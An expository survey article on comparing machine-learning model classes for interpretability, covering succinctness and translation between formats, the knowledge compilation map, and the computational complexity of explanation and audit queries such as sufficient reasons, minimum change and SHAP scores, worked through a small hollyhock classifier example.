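# Comparing model classes for interpretability by the succinctness of their representations

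## Models as ways of writing down a function

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's classifier, for example, takes the details of a loan applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". Engineers write classifiers in many formats, such as a flowchart of simple questions, a few hundred flowcharts whose outputs are combined by vote, or a neural network with millions of numerical weights. People who explain or check the decisions usually find the flowchart easier to work with than the network. A large part of interpretability research investigates how much of that difference is real and where it comes from. One strand, which grew out of theoretical computer science, compares formats by how much space each needs to express the same behaviour and how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model in that format.

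Comparing model classes by succinctness requires distinguishing a function from its representations. The function is the complete table of inputs and outputs. With n yes/no features there are 2^n possible inputs, and the function assigns a 1 or a 0 to each. For four features the table has 16 rows, but for 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to store. A representation is a shorter description from which a person or a machine can compute any row. Two representations are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. A model class is the set of all models in one format, such as decision trees or random forests, together with a measure of their size.

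### One flower in several formats

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, carry one small example through every format they study ("Boolean" means taking only the values 1 and 0, or yes and no). Their classifier decides whether a flower is a common hollyhock from four features: x1, the foliage is deciduous; x2, the leaves are heart-shaped; x3, the flowers are large; x4, the stem is light green. Five of the 16 possible inputs count as hollyhocks. They are the ones where x1 holds and either x2 holds or x3 and x4 both hold. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the function is

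x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)).

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of literals and a literal is a feature or its negation. The DNF formula that Audemard and colleagues print for the hollyhock has four terms and 14 literals in all. But a shorter one does the same job with five literals:

(x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4).

Size is a property of a representation, not of the function it represents, so a fair comparison between two model classes must use the smallest model in each class that represents a given function.

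A decision list is a sequence of rules in which the first matching rule determines the answer. The hollyhock example can be written as this list: if x1 ∧ x2, answer yes; otherwise, if ¬x1, answer no; otherwise, if x3 ∧ x4, answer yes; otherwise, answer no. Its size, again counted in literals, is five.

A decision tree is a flowchart whose branches never rejoin. The hollyhock tree tests x1 first and outputs no if x1 fails. If x1 holds, the tree tests x2 and outputs yes if x2 holds. If x2 fails, it tests x3 and outputs no if x3 fails. If x3 holds, it tests x4 and outputs the value of x4. The tree has four tests and five leaves, or nine nodes in total. No smaller tree computes the same function. All four features affect the output, so each needs a test, and a tree with four two-way tests always has five leaves.

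### The other model classes

A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may share nodes. Merging the identical leaves of the hollyhock tree gives a diagram with six nodes instead of nine, and sharing can remove far more nodes on larger functions. For example, the parity function is 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Changing any one feature changes the output, so a decision tree must test every feature on every path, which takes 2,097,151 nodes for 20 features. A decision diagram needs to record only whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs at most two nodes per feature plus two leaves, for a total of 41.

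A diagram is free if no path tests a feature twice, and ordered if all paths test the features in the same order. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) explains that any decision tree can be made free without making it larger, because a test that repeats an earlier one on the same path has a known result and can be deleted. This doesn't always work in a diagram with sharing, where two paths may reach the same node with opposite values for the feature it tests. The order of the features can also greatly affect a diagram's size. Suppose a function checks whether x1 equals y1, x2 equals y2, and so on for n pairs. An ordered diagram that reads each pair together stays small, but one that reads all the x's before any of the y's needs a separate node for each combination of x values, so it grows exponentially in n.

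Conjunctive normal form (CNF) swaps the roles of "and" and "or" in DNF, so a CNF formula is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of literals. The hollyhock in CNF is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4). DNF and CNF formulas are both special cases of circuits built from and-gates and or-gates with negation only on the inputs. A DNNF circuit (for "decomposable negation normal form") is such a circuit in which the inputs of every and-gate share no variables. The first formula above, x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)), meets that condition, but the CNF version doesn't, because two of its clauses mention x2. In a DNNF circuit, the parts of each "and" cannot place conflicting requirements on a variable, so one can find out whether any input makes the circuit output 1 by checking each part separately and combining the results.

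Tree ensembles add up the votes of many decision trees. In a random forest the votes are equal, and the forest outputs yes when a strict majority of trees votes yes. In boosted trees each tree has a weight, though popular software such as XGBoost attaches the weights to the leaves instead. A random forest can represent the hollyhock with nine very small trees: three that output x1, two that output x2, one each for x3 and x4, and two that always vote no. At least five of the nine trees then vote yes exactly when the flower is a hollyhock. Boosted trees can do the same with five trees, because weights replace the repeated copies of a tree.

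A threshold network is a neural network with yes/no inputs in which each unit outputs whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. A single unit can represent the hollyhock by checking whether 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 5. A binarized network allows only the weights +1 and −1, and its inputs are also coded as +1 or −1. Audemard and colleagues write the hollyhock as a binarized network with five hidden units, one for each positive input. Each hidden unit fires only on its own input, and the network outputs yes if any of them fires. This network is in effect a table of the positive cases, which is manageable with five cases but impractical with billions. Binarized networks can often be much smaller than this.

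Authors measure size differently. Audemard and colleagues count the nodes of a tree and the units of a network, while Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count the edges of a tree, which gives eight instead of nine for the hollyhock. That difference doesn't affect what follows, but the treatment of weights matters more. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), de Colnet and Marquis include the binary digits of the weights in the size of a network or a set of boosted trees. A weight of one million then adds only 20 digits, whereas a random forest would need a million copies of the tree to give it the same weight.

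### Succinctness and translation

With four features the differences in size are trivial. What matters is how they grow, and the standard definition looks only at growth. Class A is at least as succinct as class B if there is some polynomial p such that every model b in B has an equivalent model a in A with

size(a) ≤ p(size(b)).

Doubling the size, or squaring it, is within the allowance. Exponential growth is outside it.

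CNF and DNF, two of the logical formats in the map by Darwiche and Marquis described below, are a case where neither class is at least as succinct as the other. Take n pairs of features and a function that is 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. In CNF this needs n clauses of two literals each, but in DNF it needs 2^n terms. To see why, pick one feature from every pair and consider the input in which exactly the chosen features are 1. Some term of the DNF formula must be true on this input. That term has to mention every chosen feature, because otherwise it would still be true after a missing feature was switched to 0, which leaves that feature's pair with no 1. But a term that mentions all the features of one choice is false on the input for any other choice, so each of the 2^n choices needs its own term. With 30 pairs, the CNF formula has 60 literals and the DNF formula has more than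 a billion terms. Negating the function gives one that is small in DNF and huge in CNF.

The definition is based on the worst case. If even one family of functions needs more than polynomially larger representations in A than in B, then A is not at least as succinct as B, however compactly A represents other functions. The definition is also rather coarse, since a model a thousand times larger than the original still counts as only polynomially larger.

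A is at least as succinct as B if there is a polynomial-size translation from B to A, meaning that every model in B has an equivalent model in A whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the original. B translates into A in polynomial time if an efficient algorithm can turn each model in B into an equivalent model in A. The second condition implies the first because a polynomial-time algorithm can only produce output of polynomial size.

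The reverse fails because a small equivalent can exist without anyone having a fast way to find it, a point Darwiche and Marquis stress when they define succinctness. Suppose N is the product of two large primes. A CNF formula of modest size can encode the conditions that p and q are greater than 1, that p is no larger than q, and that p times q equals N, using extra variables for the intermediate steps of the multiplication. Exactly one input satisfies this formula, so the equivalent DNF formula is a single term that lists the digits of p and q along with the intermediate steps. That term is short, but writing it down requires factoring N, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that on an ordinary computer.

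The same gap appears among the model classes themselves. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved in 1992 that every threshold network with very large weights has an equivalent with small weights that is only polynomially bigger. De Colnet and Marquis point out that the proof does not directly provide a fast translation, partly because it relies on probabilistic arguments. They had to construct one by another method, which may make the network much deeper, and they concede that it may be impractical.

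If we can translate models in B into models in A in polynomial time, then any fast method for answering a question about models in A also works for B, because we can translate the model first and then apply the method. Even a slow translation can be worthwhile if the resulting model is small and we ask enough questions about it to make up for the time spent translating.

### P, NP and the levels above

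Complexity theory classifies questions by how hard they are to answer. P is the class of yes/no questions that some algorithm answers in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes/no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is "does any input satisfy this CNF formula?", where a satisfying input is the proof. #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as "how many inputs satisfy this formula?" The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the questions that an NP procedure could settle if it had an oracle that instantly answered other NP questions. Typical ones ask whether some choice works in every case, such as "is there a set of at most k of this applicant's features that guarantees the refusal whatever the other features are?"

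A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers strongly believe that NP is larger than P and that the second level is larger than NP, but nobody has proved either. A claim such as "no efficient algorithm answers this question for random forests" therefore depends on an unproved assumption, usually that P and NP differ. Many claims about size, including the one above about the n pairs, need no such assumption.

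### The knowledge compilation map

Ranking formats this way comes from logic-based AI and predates the current interest in explaining machine learning. Knowledge compilation means translating a function once, however much computation that takes, into a format that makes many later questions quick to answer. By the end of the 1990s there were many formats but no common standard for choosing among them. Darwiche and Marquis (2002) supplied one in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*. They ranked more than a dozen logical formats by succinctness and worked out which of eight questions can be answered in polynomial time in each format. The questions include whether any input satisfies the formula, how many inputs do, and whether two formulas are equivalent. The map also records which operations on a formula are efficient, such as negating it or fixing some of its inputs. They advised system designers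 to list the questions and operations the application needs, then choose the most succinct format that supports all of them.

On this map, DNNF circuits are strictly more succinct than free decision diagrams, which are strictly more succinct than ordered ones, and the plain list of satisfying inputs ranks last. Less succinct formats generally make more questions easy to answer. Ordered diagrams, for example, allow a fast test of equivalence, while DNNF circuits do not unless P equals NP. However, DNF formulas are less succinct than DNNF circuits and make none of the eight questions easier, so a less succinct format is not necessarily easier to inspect.

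Some of the size gaps on the original map depended on unproven assumptions. The gap between CNF and DNNF, for example, assumed that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its second level. If every CNF formula had a small equivalent DNNF circuit, small precomputed structures would make an NP-hard question easy, and the levels of the hierarchy above the second would add nothing to it. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely. The gap has since been proved without the assumption. De Colnet and Marquis cite a 2014 proof by Bova and colleagues that certain CNF formulas require DNNF circuits of exponential size.

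The map is still in use. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) adds a format based on stored example points. It finds that five of the questions are tractable for this format but fixing some of the inputs is not, which its authors regard as disqualifying. Researchers have also extended the approach from logic to machine learning by putting trained classifiers on the same kind of map. Audemard and colleagues compared seven classes of classifier on the questions, and de Colnet and Marquis compared eleven formats, including forests, boosted trees and networks, on size and translation.

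All of these maps concern yes/no features and a yes/no output. The definitions of succinctness and translation make sense for any kind of input, but the theorems need more care. Gaps in size tend to survive when features are numerical. Suppose a decision tree with numerical tests agrees with some function on all 0/1 inputs. Replacing each numerical test with the corresponding yes/no test gives an ordinary decision tree that is no larger, so a function that needs a huge yes/no tree also needs a huge numerical one. Numerical features can also be converted into yes/no features, such as "income above 40,000" and "income above 50,000". But the table of inputs then contains impossible applicants who pass the second test and fail the first, and a question about every input covers them too.

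### The dispute

De Colnet and Marquis report that people generally regard the best predictors as hard to understand, and add that models designed to be interpretable, such as decision trees and linear models, are typically not very accurate. Barceló and colleagues describe statements like "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" as folklore and try to find a provable counterpart, but they do not claim that computational complexity is the right notion of interpretability. Darwiche and Marquis had already noted a reason for caution, which is that the most powerful formats on their map are not easy for humans to read.

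People who agree that forests and networks are opaque today can still disagree about why. The opacity may be inherent, because the compactness that lets a forest express a complicated function in little space also makes answers to questions about it hard to compute. Or it may only reflect which algorithms have been found so far. De Colnet and Marquis observe that the lack of a known algorithm is often weak evidence that none can exist, and someone may yet find one, or find a translation into a format that already has one. Others argue that on many real problems a small, readable model predicts about as well as a large one, so nobody has to accept opacity for the sake of accuracy. Proofs about size and translation can do much to settle whether the opacity is inherent, but the last position is also a claim about data, so testing it requires evidence from trained models.

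## Comparing classes by which questions can be answered quickly

One way to find out whether a model class is inherently opaque is to work out how much computation it takes to answer precise questions about its models. On this view, a class is more interpretable when the answers take less computation. Barceló and colleagues formalized this idea. For a given question, they call class A strictly more interpretable than class B if the question falls in some complexity class on models in A and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class on models in B. For example, if a question takes polynomial time on decision trees and is NP-hard on neural networks, then trees are more interpretable with respect to that question, assuming that P and NP differ.

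An explanation query is a precise question about one decision, such as which features are enough to determine it. An audit query is a precise question about the whole model, such as whether raising income can ever turn an approval into a refusal. A query is tractable for a class if some algorithm answers it in time polynomial in the size of the model as written. If a class needs enormous models, even a tractable query can therefore take very long to answer.

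### Four questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues study four explanation queries, all easy to answer by hand for the hollyhock. Its tree outputs yes exactly when x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)) holds. Four digits describe each plant, with 1 for a feature it has and 0 for one it lacks, so 1100 is a plant with only the first two features.

The minimum change query is whether flipping at most k features of an input can change the output. The tree outputs "no" for 0000. Flipping x1 alone gives 1000, which is still a "no", and flipping any other single feature leaves x1 at 0, so the output is also "no". Flipping both x1 and x2 gives 1100, which the tree classifies as a hollyhock, so the minimum change is 2. For a refused loan applicant, the minimum change is the smallest number of changes that would have led to approval.

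A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Checking a sufficient reason means deciding whether a proposed set has this property. For the input 1111, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together are a sufficient reason, but x1 = 1 alone is not, because the model outputs no for 1000.

The minimum sufficient reason query is the question of whether an input has a sufficient reason with at most k features. The smallest sufficient reason for 1111 has two features, while x1 = 0 alone is enough for 0000.

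Counting completions means fixing some features and counting the settings of the rest that produce a yes. With x1 fixed to 1, the other three features have eight possible settings, and five of them produce a yes. If those three features were set by independent fair coin flips, the probability of a yes would be 5/8.

### Trees, linear units and ReLU networks

Barceló and colleagues answer these queries for three model classes with yes/no inputs: free decision diagrams, single linear units, and ReLU networks. Free decision diagrams include all decision trees. A single linear unit is a threshold network with only one unit. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the final unit applies a threshold.

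In the table below, a query is "complete" for a complexity class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class coNP is like NP, except that every "no" answer has a short proof instead of every "yes" answer.

| Query | Free decision diagrams | Single linear units | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | complete for the second level |
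| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

On a free diagram, one pass from the leaves to the root finds the minimum change. The pass labels each node with the fewest flips needed to reach a yes from there, so a yes leaf gets 0 and a no leaf gets infinity. In the hollyhock tree, again with the input 0000, the x4 node gets 1 because flipping x4 leads to a yes. The x3 node gets 2 because one must flip both x3 and x4. At the x2 node, flipping x2 takes 1 flip in total and leaving it alone takes 2, so the label is 1. The root gets 2 because one must flip x1, and reaching a yes from the node below takes 1 more flip.

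Counting works the same way. Each node stores the fraction of completions that produce a yes, which is the average of the fractions on its two branches. The fractions are 1/2 at x4, 1/4 at x3 and 5/8 at x2. Fixing x1 to 1 sends every completion to the x2 node, so the answer is 5/8 of the eight completions, or five. The pass requires the diagram to be free. If a path could test a feature twice, the algorithm might count the same flip twice or include a path that requires both values of one feature.

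For a linear unit, sorting the features by contribution replaces the pass. In the hollyhock unit, 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5, the input 1111 gives a sum of 7, to which the features contribute 3, 2, 1 and 1. Flipping the largest contributions first changes the output with the fewest flips. Here one flip is enough, because flipping x1 lowers the sum to 4. Keeping the largest contributions and assuming the worst values for the rest gives the smallest sufficient reason. Keeping x1 alone gives only 3, but keeping x1 and x2 gives 5, so two features suffice. No other choice of features can do better, because each feature's contribution is independent of the others.

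Sorting doesn't help with counting, since many different combinations of features may reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard by a reduction from a counting version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many sets of items have a total weight within a limit. The hardness depends on large weights, however. When the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can add the features one at a time and keep a table of how many combinations produce each total. With x1 fixed to 1 in the hollyhock unit, the other three features must contribute at least 2. Their eight combinations produce the totals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 ways, so five combinations again reach the threshold. Even with large weights, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage.

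Neither shortcut works for networks, because a ReLU network can simulate any circuit of logic gates without being much larger than the circuit. A unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and a unit that outputs max(0, x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes the "and" of n yes/no inputs. Counting completions for networks is therefore at least as hard as counting the satisfying inputs of an arbitrary formula. Approximating the count to within a small percentage would require distinguishing a count of zero from a count of one, which would settle whether the formula has any satisfying input.

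The minimum change query is hard on networks because it can encode the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge in a graph. Each feature stands for a node, and the network outputs yes when every edge has at least one end set to 1. The minimum change from the all-zeros input is then the size of the smallest cover. The minimum sufficient reason query is harder because it combines a search for a small set of features with a search for an input that shows the set is insufficient, and the second search is hard on a network even by itself.

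Queries are therefore easier to answer for both diagrams and linear units than for networks, which matches common opinion, though linear units only tie with networks on counting. But the table does not rank trees against linear models. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier for linear units, since the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, while counting is easier for diagrams. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of interpretability depends on which queries are chosen, and say that a more robust version would need to avoid relying on specific queries. An organisation that owes each applicant the shortest possible reason for a refusal and one that needs approval rates for groups of applicants could reasonably prefer different classes.

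### Shallow and deep networks

The hardness results for networks already apply to networks with a few layers, so the table does not show a difference between shallow and deep networks. Barceló and colleagues separate them with parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem, here the number k of allowed flips, as small. Trying every set of k features out of n takes roughly n^k steps. Some problems can be solved without k in the exponent of n. For example, finding k nodes that touch every edge of a graph takes a number of steps about 2^k times the size of the graph. But finding k nodes that are all joined to one another seems to require an exponent that grows with k.

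Problems that seem to require this growing exponent fall into levels of increasing difficulty. Barceló and colleagues use a hierarchy whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made of majority gates. They prove that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum change query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query is therefore at level 10 or below for six-layer networks (t = 1) and hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If the levels are distinct, the deeper networks are strictly less interpretable with respect to this query.

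The theorem applies only when the weights have few digits compared with the number of units. It separates only networks whose depths differ widely, so it doesn't distinguish six layers from seven. The query is also hard at both of the depths being compared. With six layers it is already hard for the first level of the hierarchy, so reducing a deeper network to six layers would not make the query quick to answer.

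### Nine queries and seven classes

Audemard and colleagues tested more queries, most of them audit queries, on more formats. The table lists the answers for the hollyhock.

| Query | Kind | Answer for the hollyhock |
|---|---|---|
| List the minimum-cardinality explanations of an input | explanation | for 1111: 1100 |
| Find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped | explanation | for 1111: x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
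| List the nearest inputs with the opposite output | explanation | for 1111: 0111 |
| Count the inputs with a given output | audit | 11 inputs get a no |
| List the inputs with a given output | audit | 0111 is one of the 11 |
| Identify features that every yes must have or must lack | audit | every yes has x1 |
| Identify features that never affect the output | audit | none |
| Identify features whose increase never turns a yes into a no | audit | all four |
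| Measure how far a class extends from a typical member | audit | from 1111, two features |

Some of these lists can be exponentially long. For them, "tractable" means that the algorithm produces each new item after a polynomial wait.

All nine queries are tractable for decision trees. Unless P equals NP, none is tractable for DNF formulas, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, threshold networks or binarized networks. Audemard and colleagues conclude that this result formally supports the intuition that decision trees are interpretable and other classifiers are not. That is a fair description of forests and networks, but DNF formulas and decision lists are sets of rules, and a short set of rules is easy for a person to read even though the queries are intractable for both classes.

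Every query on the longer list can be answered quickly for trees. This is consistent with Barceló and colleagues' finding that the minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete on trees, because the list does not include that query. A minimum-cardinality explanation is different from a smallest sufficient reason. It is a complete input that gets the same output as the original, has 1s only where the original has them, and has as few 1s as possible. For 1111 it is 1100, whose 1s form a smallest sufficient reason because raising a hollyhock feature never turns a yes into a no. For the negative input 0111, however, it is 0000, which doesn't single out x1 = 0, the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal.

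The difference in difficulty follows from the definitions. An algorithm can find a minimum-cardinality explanation on a tree in one bottom-up pass, by looking for the lowest-weight path to a leaf with the right output. A sufficient reason, by contrast, must block every path to a leaf with the wrong output. For the input 1111, it must block the hollyhock tree's three "no" leaves. Blocking the first requires fixing x1, the second x2 or x3, and the third x2 or x4. The smallest set that blocks all three is x1 and x2. With many leaves, finding the smallest such set becomes a hard covering problem.

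The longer list does include a much easier task, finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. An algorithm starts with all the features and tries them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest remain sufficient. Each check is quick for trees. The result depends on the order, though. If the algorithm tries to drop x2 first, it ends with x1, x3 and x4. None of these three can be dropped, but another sufficient reason has only two features.

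To prove hardness for the other classes, Audemard and colleagues start from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a CNF formula has a satisfying input. They first show that being able to answer any one of the nine queries on CNF formulas would be enough to solve this problem. For example, suppose we add a new feature z to a formula and consider "formula and z". The formula has no satisfying input exactly when z has no effect on the output. They then translate CNF formulas into each class in polynomial time. For a random forest, a formula with k clauses becomes k small trees, one per clause, plus k − 1 trees that always vote no. A yes needs k of the 2k − 1 votes, so the forest outputs yes only when every clause holds. For DNF formulas, they swap the roles of yes and no in the argument.

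The proof shows that some forests encode a hard logical problem, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce such forests. Audemard and colleagues call for experiments to determine how hard the queries are in practice, where solvers can answer many of them. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and suggest studying which properties make a model computationally hard to explain.

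Audemard and colleagues add that the formats they study can express every yes/no function, whereas models learned from a reasonable amount of data come from narrower classes, such as decision lists whose rules each use at most r features. This restriction alone would not remove the hardness. A CNF formula with three literals per clause can be written as a list of rules of the form "if this clause fails, output no", followed by a final "yes". Each rule uses three features, and deciding whether the list ever outputs yes is still NP-hard.

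### From one decision to all of them

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) found that an audit query, which covers every input, can be harder or easier than the corresponding explanation query, depending on the model class. The paper defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output on every input. For the hollyhock, this set must include all four features. Finding the smallest such set is tractable for decision trees, although finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the global query is coNP-complete, while the local one is higher, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For linear units the order reverses, and the local query takes polynomial time while the global one is coNP-complete.

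A uniqueness result helps with both trees and networks. A single decision may have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped, and the smallest may be hard to find. A function that isn't constant has exactly one such set that is sufficient globally, made up of the features that affect at least one output, so dropping unnecessary features in any order gives the same answer. On a tree, an algorithm can check whether a set is sufficient by comparing every yes leaf with every no leaf and confirming that their paths always disagree on some feature in the set. On a network each check is hard, but Bassan and colleagues point out that the number of checks needed is only proportional to the number of features, and that existing verification tools can carry them out.

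Auditors care whether an applicant's sex can ever change a bank's decision, and this can be hard to determine even for a linear model. Suppose the model gives sex a weight of 1, all the weights are whole numbers, and the threshold is one million. Sex changes a decision only if the other features can add up to exactly 999,999. Deciding whether they can is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when weights are large. With small weights, the table of totals described above answers it quickly. Without a limit on the weights, this query is in the same complexity class for a linear unit as for a full ReLU network, so linear models lose the advantage they had in explaining single decisions. These theorems concern yes/no features, though Bassan and colleagues report that many of them carry over to real-valued inputs.

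### Ensembles with few members

Forests are hard to query even though single trees are not, which could be due to the number of trees or their size. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* and found that the number matters more.

| Query | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
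| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | P | #P-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP-hard | complete for the second level |

Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so an algorithm can go through all combinations of leaves. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most m^k combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million, which is manageable. A hundred trees with four leaves each give about 10^60, although the total number of leaves is similar. Questions about a large forest can be hard even when its trees are small, because the translation from CNF formulas turns a three-literal clause into a tree with only three tests.

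Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. This conclusion does not extend to forests with hundreds of trees, because the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm for these queries avoids this growth in general.

Linear units lose their advantage even faster, since two of them are enough to make the minimum change query NP-complete. If one unit requires a total of at least T and the other requires a total of at most T, both vote yes only when the total is exactly T, which is the subset-sum problem again. Five linear units raise the minimum sufficient reason query to the second level. So two readable models combined by a vote can be harder to explain than one large tree. Bassan and colleagues state that their findings extend to discrete and real-valued inputs and to classifiers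 with more than two outputs.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

The queries so far cover every setting of the features, including impossible ones such as an income above 50,000 but not above 40,000. A candidate sufficient reason may fail solely because of one such input. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies queries that ignore these inputs. It pairs the classifier with an out-of-distribution detector, a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. A sufficient reason then has to fix the classifier's output only on inputs that the detector accepts.

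This makes explanations more relevant but often much harder to compute. Under mild conditions, a query on the classifier and detector together is at least as hard as the same query on the detector alone. If the classifier is a decision tree and the detector is a ReLU network, queries become as hard as those in the network column of the first table. This is a realistic worry, because recognising a plausible image or applicant can be harder than classifying one. Amir and colleagues note that their analysis, too, is worst-case, and that a simpler detector that only approximates the realistic inputs might make queries easier.

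The increase does not occur when both models are decision trees. Attaching a copy of the detector to every leaf of the classifier gives a tree whose size is at most about the product of the two trees' sizes. Amir and colleagues' claim that the same holds for free decision diagrams is doubtful, because chaining two diagrams may produce paths that test a feature twice, and the map by Darwiche and Marquis lists combining two free diagrams with "and" as intractable unless P equals NP. Linear units do not combine this way. The minimum change query is already NP-complete for a linear classifier with a linear detector, by a similar argument that uses two thresholds to confine a weighted sum.

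### Feature scores and additive models

Many practitioners explain a decision with a score for each feature instead of a sufficient reason. The most popular scores are SHAP values, which adapt the Shapley value from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in the set S have the values they take in the input and the rest are random. With n features, the score of feature i is

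φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, over all orders in which one could reveal the features. For the hollyhock input 1111, with each feature an independent coin flip, the scores are about 0.43 for x1, 0.14 for x2, and 0.06 each for x3 and x4. They add up to 11/16, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 5/16.

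The sum that defines a SHAP score has exponentially many terms, but on a decision tree with independent features an algorithm can group sets of the same size and finish in polynomial time. When features depend on each other, the difficulty depends on the version of the score. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. Conditional SHAP, which draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, is NP-hard on decision trees when the distribution comes from a finite dataset. Interventional SHAP, which draws the missing features without regard to the known ones, remains tractable on trees. The widely used programs TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP typically compute the interventional version, which can average over combinations of features that no applicant could have.

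Whether SHAP values are tractable for a tree ensemble depends on how it combines the outputs of its trees. If the ensemble adds them up to give a numerical score, its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so they are tractable whenever the trees' values are. If it applies a threshold to give a yes or no, its SHAP values are no longer these sums, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing them is intractable even with independent features. A bank could therefore quickly compute SHAP values for the risk score behind a decision but not, in general, for the decision itself. They also prove that SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks, even in the simplest version, which takes the missing features from one fixed reference input.

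Two results narrow down when SHAP values are hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues' work on ensembles shows that the computation is tractable for thresholded ensembles with a fixed number of trees when features are independent. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for tensor networks, which represent a function by linked arrays of numbers, and uses it to show that width is a central obstacle to computing SHAP values for binarized neural networks.

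Additive models are a useful test of how far results for yes/no features extend, because people often regard them as readable. Such a model computes

β_0 + β_1·f_1(x_1) + … + β_n·f_n(x_n),

and a classifier then applies a threshold. One can plot each component f_i as a curve and read off the effect of its feature. With yes/no features, every component takes only two values, so the classifier is equivalent to a linear unit. As one would expect, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find minimum changes and sufficient reasons tractable in this case, and counting #P-complete unless the coefficients are small.

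With continuous features, how quickly a query can be answered depends on the component functions. The sorting argument uses the highest and lowest values of each component, which are easy to find for the smooth piecewise polynomials of classical additive models but not for neural networks. When the components are neural networks, the minimum change query becomes NP-complete, even though each network has only one input.

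Continuous features can also make a query easier. Checking whether a feature ever affects a yes/no decision is coNP-complete when features take a few fixed values, but tractable for the smooth models with continuous inputs. When values are fixed, the total of the other components may never fall in the narrow range where the feature would matter. Continuous inputs let that total take any value between its minimum and maximum, so an algorithm needs to check only those two values. Bassan and colleagues report that the type of input does not make this difference for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks.

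## Comparing classes by which translate into which

A query is tractable for a class of models if it can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the model. Ranking classes by their tractable queries therefore compares a tree with a forest or network of similar size, and those models usually compute different functions. Someone who wants to replace a forest with a tree that makes exactly the same decisions also needs to know how large that tree will be. If the tree is exponentially larger than the forest, there is no gain in answering queries in time polynomial in the tree's size.

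If we judge interpretability by tractability alone, full tables of inputs and outputs are more interpretable than decision trees, even though nobody could store the table for 300 features. A table for n binary features has 2^n rows, which we count as its size. To find a minimum sufficient reason for an input, an algorithm can go through all 2^n sets of features and, for each set, check the rows that agree with the input on it. This takes about 4^n steps, the square of the table's size, so the query is tractable for tables, although it is NP-complete for decision trees.

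### A vote among 21 features

The majority function on 21 features outputs yes when at least 11 of them are 1. A random forest can represent it with 21 trees, each of which tests one feature and outputs its value. Each tree has three nodes, so the forest has 63 nodes.

The smallest equivalent decision tree has 705,432 leaves. An input with exactly 11 ones reaches a yes leaf, and the path to that leaf must test all 11 of those features. Otherwise one of them could switch to 0 without changing the path, and the tree would output yes for an input with only ten ones. Two different inputs with exactly 11 ones can't share a leaf, because the path tests every 1 of the first input and the second input has a 0 at one of those places. So the tree needs a separate yes leaf for each of the (21 choose 11) = 352,716 ways to place 11 ones among 21 features. The same argument with ones and zeros swapped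 shows that it also needs 352,716 no leaves. That makes at least 705,432 leaves in total, and a tree that reads the features in order and stops once it has seen 11 ones or 11 zeros has exactly that many.

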